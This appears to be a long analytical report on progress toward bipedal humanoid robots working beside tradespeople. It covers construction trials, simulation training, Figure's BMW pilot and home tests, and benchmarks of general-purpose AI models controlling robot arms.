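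Robot patrols are a poor guide to whether bipeds will work with tradespeople, because four legs are more stable than two and a patrol robot hardly needs arms. A biped makes more sense when a robot has to reach, hold and carry in places built for people, but contractors have tried robots much less for that kind of work.

### Robots that handle tools and materials

The parent group, Kawada Technologies, has come closest to having a biped do a building worker's job. It has rebuilt the internal systems of HRP-2, an older full-body humanoid, and begun operational tests at its construction company's equipment centre. Báo Xây dựng's *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages* (2025) reports that the group wants the robot to sort, organise and carry the reusable parts that crews need to put up bridges. There is too little of this work to justify a specialised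 machine, so a general-purpose robot might be worth having.

Carrying parts for a bridge crew is similar to carrying boxes for the electrician in the kitchen example, but it takes place in a depot, which changes less than a building site and which its owner can rearrange to suit the robot. If Kawada moves HRP-2 onto a site and has it bring parts to the crew, that would satisfy the pilot reading. The group intends its humanoids to work beside people on construction sites as well as in factories, but the 2025 report describes tests only at the equipment centre.

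Other robots use tools but depend on an operator. At a technology show in Tokyo in September 2026, a prototype from the engineering company THK hammered a nail into wood, and ugo Nova, a semi-humanoid with two arms, drilled. People controlled both remotely, according to Africanews' *From nail hammering to drilling, Japan’s new robots push physical AI forward* (2026). Ugo wants to collect training data with its robot, so the operator's work might later help make robots autonomous.

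At Syracuse University in the United States, the engineer Yizhi Liu and the doctoral student Yanxi Liu built a system that lets a humanoid robot watch construction workers and copy their movements. The robot reproduced 30 skills and tasks that workers had shown it, according to Syracuse University's *Civil and Environmental Engineering Research Team Develops Humanoid Robot*. But copying a movement is only part of a trade skill, because someone drilling into a wall also has to adjust to the force of the drill and the hardness of the wall.

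For welding, engineers have preferred robots that can cling to steel. *Робот с ИИ блеснул мастерством на стройплощадке в Китае*, published by Zakon.kz, describes a Chinese machine with a human-like upper body that can grind with one arm and weld with the other. It weighs about 90 kg, holds on with electromagnets and draws power through a cable, so battery life doesn't limit it. In October, Kawasaki Heavy Industries showed a small four-legged prototype for welding and painting ships. The company plans trials in 2027 and practical use in 2028, according to PortNews' *Kawasaki Heavy Industries unveils hull-climbing shipbuilding robot*. Kawasaki also wants a humanoid in general service, but only by 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kawasaki Heavy Industries Unveils Climb-Capable Shipyard Robot*.

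| Robot | Two legs? | Tools or materials? | Autonomous? | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Yes | No | In a test area | Site engineers |
| Shimizu's humanoid | Probably | Only a camera | On a set route | Site managers |
| HRP-2 | Yes | Bridge parts (the aim) | Unclear | Depot workers |
| ugo Nova | Unclear | Drill | No | Nobody yet |
| Syracuse's humanoid | Unclear | 30 copied skills | After watching a person | Nobody yet |
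| Chinese welding robot | No, it clings | Welder and grinder | Unclear | Welders |

None of these is a clear case of a biped doing manual work by itself beside a tradesperson on a real site. Each of those elements exists separately, though, and a company could try to combine them within sixteen months. Tilbury Douglas plans about a year of further trials from spring 2026, which would leave it another year to try something more ambitious before Clark's date. Buckle has so far shown no wish to do so. He deliberately chose inspection and says the robot is not there to replace anyone.

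Demand is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Britain's Construction Industry Training Board estimates that the industry needs 251,000 extra workers by 2028, according to Bricks & Bytes Bulletin. The same article reports that the consultancy McKinsey puts large-scale use of robots in construction a decade away, and that Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley expects slow adoption of humanoids until the mid-2030s. Both forecasts are compatible with a few robots starting work in 2028. Buckle had expected robots like the G1 to arrive about three years later than they did.

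### How the robots learn to walk

A biped's software has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026), and robots now learn most of this skill by trial and error in a computer simulation.

Engineers first build a virtual copy of the robot, with the right weights, joints and motors. A neural network controls this copy. Many times a second, the network receives the angle of each joint, the tilt of the body and the robot's intended speed, and outputs a new target position for each joint. At first the outputs are more or less random, and the virtual robot falls over at once.

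The simulation then scores each attempt. Nathan Wallace, a British robot engineer, says in Antena 3's *Sunt aici să te ajut să strălucești la job* that the robot learns to balance because it is rewarded for standing and penalised for falling. Engineers also reward it for moving at the requested speed and may penalise it for jerky movements or wasted energy. After each batch of attempts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the movements that led to high scores more likely.

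The simulation matters because the robot needs so many attempts. A million ten-second attempts would take one real robot about 116 days of nonstop practice, and it would probably wear out or break long before the end. A thousand virtual robots practising at once would need less than three hours, even if the simulation ran no faster than real life. Alpha, a British humanoid, learned to walk in 48 hours of virtual training, according to BNT's *Британска компания твърди, че е създала AI мозък*.

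The last step is to copy the network to the real robot. A network that has practised in only one perfect simulation often fails at this point, because real motors respond late and real floors are softer or more slippery than the virtual one. Engineers therefore vary the friction, the slope, the height of steps and the weight of the robot in the simulation, and give the robot random pushes. If the variation is wide enough, real conditions fall within the range the robot has already practised. In *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says today's robots can recover from a stumble because of this kind of practice.

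### The blind gymnast

The method works best when the simulation closely matches reality, which is why robots can look so good in videos. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. A robot can perform a difficult routine from practice alone, as a gymnast might blindfolded, but if it meets a kerb or a wall that wasn't in the routine, it can't adapt and falls.

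At the World Humanoid Robot Games in China in the summer of 2026, one robot ran 100 metres about two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Taylor reports that nobody had programmed it to stop, so it ran at full speed into a cushioned wall behind the finish. The sprint shows that the robot's legs are strong enough for a building site, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot would notice obstacles there, such as a bucket.

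Adding random obstacles to the simulation helps prepare robots for the kinds of obstacles that engineers think of. To include more of the mess of real life, some companies also train robots in a world model, an AI system that generates an interactive video of a whole scene. But world models have difficulty with situations unlike those in the recordings they learned from, and people still have to make those recordings. Hardly any data of this kind exists for construction, according to Bricks & Bytes Bulletin.

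### What a building site adds

A robot that misplaces its foot by a few centimetres on a flat floor can recover with the next step, but on a narrow stair the same mistake can send it down the whole flight. Even four-legged robots have trouble with staircases that differ from the ones in their training. Stairs on a building site may also be unfinished, wet or dusty. Douglas reportedly climbs stairs, but Buckle still describes stability as a limitation, and with a handler nearby it is hard to know how well the robot would manage alone.

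Cables are a different problem because they are thin enough for a sensor to miss and they move when a foot touches them, so a robot may get caught in one that looked harmless. A simulation that treats obstacles as fixed blocks gives the robot no practice with cables that move. Douglas's task of reporting trailing leads is useful to people, but the robot also has to avoid tripping over the leads.

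Mud changes under a robot's weight, so a foot may sink, slide or stick, and the robot detects this only after it has shifted its balance. Engineers can simulate slippery ground fairly easily by lowering the friction, but ground that gives way and sticks to the foot is harder to model. Bricks & Bytes Bulletin lists wet and uneven ground among the conditions that current humanoids handle poorly, along with ladders, scaffolding and the cramped spaces where pipes and cables run.

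Clutter mostly makes it harder for the robot to choose a path, and good balance doesn't help with that. A corridor that was clear on yesterday's map may have a stack of plasterboard in it today. The robot has to notice the change, decide whether it can get past, and sometimes take another route. A set route like the one at Torch Tower avoids much of this problem, but only if people keep the route clear.

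Most of these difficulties grow when the robot does a tradesperson's work. Carrying a box of light fittings shifts the robot's weight forward and may block its camera's view of the floor. Drilling into a joist pushes it backwards, and the push stops suddenly when the bit breaks through. It has to keep its balance without letting go of the drill or stepping on the electrician, and it could injure someone if it falls. Battery life is a smaller obstacle. Douglas runs for about two hours on a charge, which is enough for a morning round, but an eight-hour day beside a tradesperson would take about four charges.

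A large contractor can make a site easier for a robot by keeping one route swept, giving it a lift to use and having a handler ready, as Tilbury Douglas does. A biped might carry materials to tradespeople on such a site well before it could cope with an ordinary house, where the electrician has no handler to spare and the hallway is full of other workers' tools.

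## Figure's robots at BMW's plant in South Carolina

The best-documented record of repeated work by a bipedal robot comes from a car factory, which is a much easier place for a biped than a building site. In 2025 Figure 02, a biped made by the Californian company Figure AI, loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure says the deployment lasted eleven months, and BMW says ten.

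The robot took over a job that a person normally does, picking metal parts from a rack or bin and setting three of them on a fixture, a frame that holds them while industrial robot arms weld them. It had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in two seconds, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. By the end it had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars. BMW Group gives the same totals for parts and cars. They work out to about three parts per car, so the robot's contribution to each car was apparently to load three metal parts.

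The eleven months include a long period of preparation. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which is consistent with Figure's mention of six months of daily running. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, spoke of a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But in April a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot had only practised outside production hours until March, and that since then a single robot had been doing one limited task on the live line. Two robots had taken part by the end of the pilot, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

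One or two robots did one task for about six months. This was still far more than a demonstration, because the line was making cars for customers and the robot had to work day after day.

### Speed, accuracy and breakdowns

Dividing 90,000 parts by 1,250 hours gives 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The Czech news site Volny did the same calculation and concluded that nobody can tell whether the result is good, because carmakers publish almost no comparisons between people and humanoids on the same job.

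Figure published the pace that the job required. The robot had to complete each cycle of three parts within 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for the loading itself. It averaged 72 parts an hour, or 150 seconds per cycle. The required pace was nearly 129 parts an hour, so the robot averaged about 56% of that.

This comparison may understate the robot's speed, because the 1,250 hours could include time when the line was stopped or the robot was waiting for the fixture's door to open. A robot that met the 84-second limit every time but had work only 56% of the time would produce the same average. Figure could resolve this by publishing the cycle times it measured.

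| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds | None (the totals imply an average of 150) |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | More than 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |

Figure did not report how many interventions the robots needed, and this is the omission that matters most for Clark's forecast. The company wrote that it learned from "every intervention logged", so there were some, but one a week would have very different implications from ten a day. In a factory, a technician can walk over and reset the robot, but an electrician working alone in a kitchen would have to stop work to do it.

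BimmerLife (2024) reported that Figure released a video in November 2024 of the robot making up to 1,000 placements a day. It averaged 720 per ten-hour shift over the later deployment, but it hadn't necessarily become slower, since "up to" describes its best day. Adcock said at the time of the video that the cycle had to be four minutes shorter to meet production standards. If he meant the same 84-second standard, the robot had started at more than five minutes a load, which gives some idea of how much work went into this one chore.

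Figure reports "minimal" hardware failures but gives no count. It says the forearm, which has to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating, failed most often. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For Figure 03, the next model, the engineers removed that board and the cables that flexed with the wrist, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

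This is a sensible repair, but a fault in the forearm is discouraging for trade work. Tesla's executives also named the hands as their most difficult hardware. Handling thin sheet metal puts fairly little strain on a wrist, whereas a drill shakes it and twists it hard when the bit jams. A forearm that lasts six months loading parts might fail much sooner using a drill.

Neither company has published what the pilot cost or how many engineers Figure kept at the plant to support it. Volny found no public proof that any humanoid on a factory line had paid for itself. BMW says the pilot showed "measurable added value" but doesn't give the measurement. It has since invited Figure back, which suggests it was satisfied, though a large carmaker can afford to continue an experiment just to learn from it.

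### A harder job for Figure 03

BMW announced the next experiment on 25 June 2026. Torka explained in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that Figure 03 would move from the body shop to logistics to do a job called sequencing. Cars of different versions follow each other down an assembly line, so workers need the parts in the same order as the cars. The parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot has to pick them out and put them in a trolley in the right order, and an automatic vehicle then takes them to the line.

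Sequencing is harder than loading the welding fixture because the parts lie differently each time. One may have rotated or slipped partly under another, so a robot repeating a fixed series of movements would soon miss a part. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot taking thin-walled parts with both hands while stepping and shifting its weight to keep its balance. The robot also pulls a heavy metal cart on castors. One AI model, Helix 02, controls the hands, arms, torso and feet together. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

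This was still at an early stage in June. Figure called it a "first demonstration" of the work at the plant, and BMW's head of production control and logistics there said he was looking forward to deploying the robot. Neither company reported the robot's speed or error rate.

No results seem to have followed. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reported that Adcock told his staff in early November that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03, at a cost 90% below its predecessor's, and had finished designing Figure 04, but it doesn't mention BMW. A month later, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) observed that Figure had published few numbers from any deployment. The lack of results isn't necessarily a bad sign, because Figure published its totals for Figure 02 only after that pilot ended. But for now the main evidence from BMW is still Figure 02's simpler job. Figure stopped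 using the last Figure 02 robots on 30 September 2026 and sent most of them to a foundry in Finland for recycling, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*.

### Two endurance tests

Figure has published more about how long Figure 03 can run. In May 2026 it livestreamed the robots sorting 249,560 packages over about 200 hours, or about one every three seconds. Yeniçağ reports that each robot worked for three to four hours, then charged while another took over. NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026) gives the shifts as eight hours, which is hard to reconcile with a battery that lasts five.

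A livestream is better evidence than an edited clip because viewers can see the mistakes. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot had knocked off the conveyor. She also pointed out that the robots did only a small part of the sorting work in a real logistics centre, where someone also has to handle exceptions. A team of robots took turns to reach the 200 hours, so we can infer little from the total about how long any one of them would run before it broke.

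The treadmill test in October came closer to answering that question because it used one robot. Adcock described it as a side project to find weak points in the hardware. After nine days the robot had walked about 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps, averaging 2.6 kilometres an hour, about half a person's walking speed. It drew power through a cable, so the test did not measure battery life. Infobae's *Nueve días caminando sin parar* (2026) adds that Figure did not disclose all the conditions, and that walking on a treadmill is very different from moving through real spaces and handling objects.

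Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες* put the total at 679 kilometres four days later. The robot had slowed from about 62 kilometres a day to about 30. Somebody may have slowed the belt, or the robot may have stopped for repairs, which would matter more because the test was meant to find faults.

Figure estimates that Figure 02 took about 1.2 million steps over its whole deployment at BMW. The treadmill robot took as many in nine days, so the test is fairly good evidence that the newer legs can last through months of factory work. It provides no evidence about the forearm, the part that kept failing.

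### A working day away from the dock

Figure 03's battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for five hours at what Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* calls peak performance. It charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes, and probably somewhat longer because batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill. The robot can charge without a cable by standing on a pad that sends power to coils in its feet.

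In a factory this is a small inconvenience. A robot that starts an eight-hour day with a full battery can work for five hours, charge for 70 minutes and work until the end, which adds up to nearly seven hours. Two robots can also take turns, as they did in the package test. (Figure hasn't explained how it kept Figure 02 powered through ten-hour shifts at BMW.)

A robot that left for a customer's house at eight in the morning, with no dock there, would stop by one o'clock at the latest. If it needed charging after three or four hours, as in the package test, it would stop by noon. The electrician would have a heavy, idle machine in the house for the rest of the day.

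An electrician could bring the charging pad in the van and plug it into an ordinary British socket, which can supply 2 kilowatts. Half an hour of charging at lunchtime would add about one kilowatt-hour, enough for a little over two hours of work, so the robot could carry on until about 3:40 p.m. But electricians have often switched the power off when they are rewiring a kitchen, so they would need to plan the charging.

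Spare batteries would suit a tradesperson better, since anyone with a cordless drill already carries them. In November 2025 Agibot's A2 humanoid walked 106 kilometres to Shanghai in three days on batteries that its team could change without switching it off, as Thubron reported in *China's humanoid robot walks for 66 miles, setting a new world record*. It crossed asphalt, paving, bridges and slopes, and a small team followed it for at least part of the way. Figure, by contrast, made the battery's steel case part of the structure of its robot's torso, which saves weight but probably makes a quick change on site impractical.

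A five-hour battery life is much better than the two hours that Douglas, Tilbury Douglas's patrol robot, gets from a charge. A contractor with power on site could fairly easily use a robot that runs for five hours. Battery life looks like a minor problem for Clark's forecast, and a much smaller one than whether the robot can do the work.

### Other factories and warehouses

BMW chose a wheeled humanoid, Hexagon's AEON, for its plant in Leipzig, Germany. It planned to use the robot to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components, according to Just Auto. Wheels make sense on a factory floor, where robots may not need to walk far. Figure 02's totals work out at about 40 steps and 11 metres of walking for each load of three parts, and a wheeled robot could have covered that distance just as well. Manufacturers are therefore likely to learn more about robots' arms and hands than about their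 legs from work in car factories.

Several other companies use bipeds, including the factories that buy UBTECH's Walker S. Agility Robotics is arguably ahead of Figure, because its Digit is already in commercial use, while Figure's work for BMW has been a pilot. Mercedes-Benz is testing the American company Apptronik's Apollo robot for moving materials around its Berlin plant and has invested tens of millions of euros in the partnership, according to Volny.

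Renault has the boldest plan of any carmaker. It has invested in the French company Wandercraft and wants ten of its Calvin humanoids at work by the end of 2026, then 350 in its French and Spanish plants by the end of 2027. Volny calls the thirty-five-fold increase extraordinarily ambitious, especially since Renault says that human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable. Renault already runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, so it knows what makes a robot worth keeping. If it meets the target, hundreds of humanoids will be in ordinary car plants four months before Clark's date.

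Hyundai is more cautious. It tried Atlas, Boston Dynamics' biped, in a pilot in October 2025 and plans to put it to work from 2028. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and can arrange its factories as it likes, so it has about as much reason to start early as any company. If Hyundai expects to begin in 2028, expecting bipeds in occupied houses by April of that year seems optimistic. The comparison isn't exact, because Hyundai wants robots reliable enough for production, while Clark predicted only that useful work would begin.

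Carmakers want humanoids because many of their factories are old buildings with passages, shelves and handles made for people, and rebuilding them around conventional robots can cost more than the robots. This reason applies even more strongly to tradespeople's work in occupied houses, since nobody will rebuild a home to suit a robot. But Volny also cites McKinsey's view that a huge gap separates a successful pilot from large-scale use that makes commercial sense, and a small building firm has far less money than BMW to spend on closing it.

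### From a welding station to a kitchen

Figure 02 did useful work on two legs for months, which is a large part of what Clark predicted. If he had said "factory workers", the BMW pilot would come close to satisfying the repeated-work reading, depending on how often people had to step in. But the robot didn't work in partnership with a tradesperson. It took over a chore from a worker and passed its parts to welding machines, and factories usually keep powerful robots apart from people.

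The robots' physical abilities should transfer best. A robot that can place sheet metal to within 5 millimetres can probably hold a light fitting against a ceiling accurately enough if it can reach. Legs that last more than a million steps on a treadmill should keep working on walks to and from a van, if the robot doesn't fall. These abilities are advances on those of earlier robots, whose makers promised useful work decades ago.

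The skill of loading one fixture is much less useful for a tradesperson working in a kitchen. Figure took about ten months to go from first running Figure 02 to fully deploying it on that one task. BMW could justify the effort because the robot then repeated the same movements about 240 times a shift. An electrician's helper might hold a fitting, fetch a box of clips and move a ladder, then never repeat any of those tasks in that room. Volny describes humanoids slowing down or stopping when they encounter a different part, a new position or an unplanned situation, all of which are common in building work.

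People easily overlook this difference when they watch a robot with arms and a head. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics made a similar point in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), saying that a dancing humanoid invites more misleading assumptions than a robot arm making the same moves. A person who can load sheet metal all day can also carry a ladder upstairs without training, but nobody can assume the same of Figure 02.

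Mistakes would also be more serious. Figure's target of 99% allows about two failed loads in a shift of 240, which a technician can fix. A robot that helped an electrician 50 times a day with the same reliability would fail about once every two days. That failure rate might be acceptable if the robot only dropped packets of screws, but not if it dropped light fittings on the electrician. The 99% target was also for a single task after months of preparation. In Figure's own trials in unfamiliar homes, the robot completed only 56% of its tasks.

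Sequencing is a better test of what a tradesperson needs. A robot that can find the right part in a mixed container could perhaps find the right junction box in the back of a van, and pulling a loaded cart is similar to bringing materials as far as a customer's doorstep. The most useful result from Spartanburg would be how well Figure 03 handles a type of part that is new to it. It will be of little use to an electrician by 2028 if its engineers need weeks to prepare it for each new part. But if it can start on a new part the same day, with few mistakes, the ten months that Figure 02 needed will be a much weaker guide to the future. BMW builds several versions of the X3 in the hall where Figure 03 works, so BMW and Figure may already have some of this data.

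## AI models that control robots in unfamiliar places

A robot helping a tradesperson would enter a different room every few days, so nobody could prepare it for each one as Figure prepared Figure 02 for its welding station. Clark thinks the main thing robots lack is brains, so his forecast depends heavily on whether an AI model can control a robot in an unfamiliar place.

Two kinds of AI model can now control robots in unfamiliar places to some extent. Robotics companies build vision-language-action models (VLAs) specifically for robots. Since September 2026, researchers have also connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra directly to robot arms, with surprisingly good results.

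### How a vision-language-action model works

Suppose an electrician asks a robot to pick up a light fitting from a worktop. The robot's cameras take pictures, and the image and language part of the VLA converts the pictures and the electrician's words into long lists of numbers. Engineers usually take this part from a model already trained on a huge collection of pictures and text. This earlier training, called pretraining, lets the VLA connect the words "light fitting" with a shape on the worktop even if nobody has shown the robot one before.

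The image and language part is large and slow, so many designs add a smaller, faster motor part. This part receives numbers from the larger one, along with the latest pictures and the angle of each joint, and outputs the next small movement of the arms and fingers. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Helix, Figure's VLA, does this 200 times a second. Some VLAs output movements one piece at a time, much as a chatbot outputs words. Others start with a random movement and refine it over several passes until it is smooth.

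A biped also has to stay upright while it reaches. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a separate neural network for balance, which replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Like the walking networks in other bipeds, it was trained in simulation.

Engineers train the motor part on demonstrations. A person steers a robot through the task while a computer records the pictures and the person's movements. Training then adjusts the network until it outputs nearly the same movements when it receives the same pictures. In early 2025 Figure's *Helix* stated that teaching a robot one new behaviour took thousands of demonstrations or hours of programming by an expert.

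A network trained only on perfect demonstrations may also fail to recover from its own mistakes. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left, the fitting may tip over. The network has no example of a tipped fitting to copy, so its next movement may make things worse. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes one remedy. The company discarded slow and failed demonstrations but kept those in which the person corrected a mistake.

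Practice is another remedy. The robot learns by trial and error, as bipeds learn to walk, and a person or a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A person can also take over when the robot goes wrong, and engineers can add the correction to the training data. The network then learns from its own mistakes, which may be quite different from a human's.

A VLA can go through all of this and still fail in the house next door, because it may have learned the details of one kitchen instead of the task. The usual solution is to train it on more varied data. Physical Intelligence, a Californian robotics company, found that a VLA with little pretraining represented recordings of people and recordings of robots very differently. After pretraining on more varied robot data, it represented them much more similarly. Such a model can learn from recordings of people, which is useful because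 there are far more people than robots to record.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty new homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the results of a large test of this idea in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure 03 robots running a new VLA, Helix 2.5, collected toys, folded towels and made beds. They completed the task in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

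Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, and they were strict. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the details:

| Task | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collect toys | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Bring the four corners of each towel together to within an inch | Three minutes per towel |
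| Make the bed | Pull the pillows and both duvet corners into the top third, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

A robot that collected 14 toys out of 15 got no credit. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety.

The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the model. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure had trained Helix 2.5 for each of the three tasks with data from other places. It then used one version per task in all 30 homes, without adjusting it to any of them.

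For comparison, Figure trained a second model with the same design and task data, but without pretraining on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. The second model succeeded in only 9% of attempts (8.3% according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). The scorers did not know which model was controlling the robot.

Figure's result is good evidence for Clark's view that robots' AI models limit them more than their bodies do. Figure changed only the model's training, and the success rate rose sixfold despite any flaws in the robot's hands or balance.

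Helix 2.5 is weaker evidence for Clark's expectation that general AI progress will carry over to robots. The previous version, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on pictures and text. Helix 2.5 was trained from scratch on Index, a very large collection of human movement. Its improvement therefore came from a different kind of data than the text and code behind the achievements Clark listed at Oxford.

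Helix 2.5 also needed less preparation than Helix 02, which Figure had to train on data from the place where it would work. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at a single site. If the trend continues, the ten months at BMW will soon be a poor guide to how long it takes to teach a robot a new job.

The robots were still slow. In one of Figure's videos, a robot running Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In another, a robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half. When it failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from a different angle.

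The 56% result also doesn't mean that the robot can do 56% of household jobs, as Genbeta points out. Figure chose three tasks with light objects that are hard to break, and it ran the test itself. It also cautions that nobody has yet solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. But collecting toys is fairly similar to picking packaging and offcuts off a kitchen floor, which an electrician's helper would have to do a lot.

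### General-purpose models at the controls

A general-purpose model controls a robot more simply. It receives the instruction, camera pictures and each arm's current position, and outputs a target position, tilt and opening width for the gripper. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. The model then receives new pictures and outputs the next target.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that Astra beat the best VLAs at handling objects, citing one study from NVIDIA and another by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on average over 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised robot models.

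Astra's lead was small, and the averages hide very different strengths:

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| Changed objects and scenes | 31% | 11% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Many steps | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

Astra arranged objects to complete an equation in 40% of attempts, a task no specialised model ever completed. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, while the best specialised model succeeded in 79%. In one attempt, Astra knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

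The comparison was slightly unfair to the specialised models, because Astra received a written description of each task and they didn't. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) points out that the specialised models may also have had no training data for the open-ended tasks. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would have beaten Astra by about 24% to 20%. The result is still relevant to tradespeople, though, because a robot helper in an unfamiliar kitchen would constantly meet tasks it hadn't been trained for.

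Later work has also made Astra's lead more convincing. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* used a better interface between the model and the robot, which raised Astra's success rate from 22.5% to 36%, so the earlier result was partly due to the interface. The rate rose to 47% when Astra received one demonstration of each task. Without a demonstration, Astra still reached 34% on the tasks that were not open-ended.

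GPT-5.5, a model from an earlier generation, succeeded in less than 1% of attempts with the same interface as Astra in the first study. OpenAI didn't build either model for robots, so Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 is the best support I know of for Clark's expectation that progress in general AI will spread to the physical world.

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on five sets of tasks. On a set that changes the lighting, camera position and layout, Astra succeeded in 83.5% of attempts, almost the same as the 83.9% that Physical Intelligence reported for its VLA π0.5. Across all five sets, Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on understanding the instruction, but in only 36% at tasks that depended on precision and 33% at tasks with many steps.

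Some of the failures came from not planning ahead. When told to put a bowl in a drawer, Astra opened the drawer first, which blocked the arm's path to the bowl. Astra also did badly with a simulated humanoid that had fingers instead of grippers, succeeding in 19% of attempts, compared with about 60% for the best specialised model. This is discouraging for Clark's forecast, because a robot would probably need something like fingers to use a tradesperson's tools.

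So "brains" covers at least two abilities. General-purpose models are already fairly good at working out what to do in a new place, but much worse at carrying out the movements. *VICTR* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a small trial with real robot arms, in which Astra planned capably but specialised models were better at carrying out the plan.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra combined with π0.5. Astra corrected the target and positioned the arm, then π0.5 took over the movement. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks.

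A biped needs such a combination in any case, because Astra is far too slow to keep it upright. In the Galbot Team's simulation, a 30-second walk took 250 replies from Astra, at about 40 seconds each. The simulation had to pause for these replies, for nearly three hours in total, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting.

### Real arms, and what they cost to run

Simulation can overstate how well a model performs, since real arms sag and real cameras shift. Zhou and colleagues also had Astra control a real two-armed robot on wheels. Without a demonstration, it succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts. It put a block in a bowl every time but never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper and had a peach in the way. After one demonstration of a similar task, it succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts, including three of the five with the mango.

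Five attempts per task is a small sample, and the effect of demonstrations is not settled. Zhang and colleagues found that one demonstration lowered Astra's success rate in simulation from 23% to 18% with pictures and arm positions, and to 13% with text, so the format seems to matter a lot. They stopped their tests on real robots because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment.

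*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison on real hardware. It tested nine general-purpose models with the same pair of robot arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task in each setting and at most 40 movements per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

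These scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with Helix 2.5's 56%. For example, a model that put two of three objects in the safe scored 50%. The models completed fairly few tasks. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, they stood up one bottle six times and never both. But the limit of 40 movements lowered the scores. Leet and colleagues are almost certain that every model would have completed more tasks if allowed more movements, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) likewise found that tests with the usual step limits can seriously underestimate Astra.

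Extra movements take time, however, and time matters to an electrician. Leet and colleagues measured how long each model took per completed stage, such as putting one object in the safe, and what the AI company would charge for it. A job of 50 such stages would work out roughly as follows:

| Model and setting | Time for 50 stages | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, fastest service | 55 minutes | $226 |
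| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1 hour 25 minutes | $61 |
| Astra, high effort | 1 hour 35 minutes | $84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 hours 30 minutes | $19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 hours | $49 |

A person could probably do 50 stages like these in ten minutes. Argon took so long to choose its movements that an arm sometimes overheated from holding itself up. No electrician would pay for this today, even if the robot itself were free.

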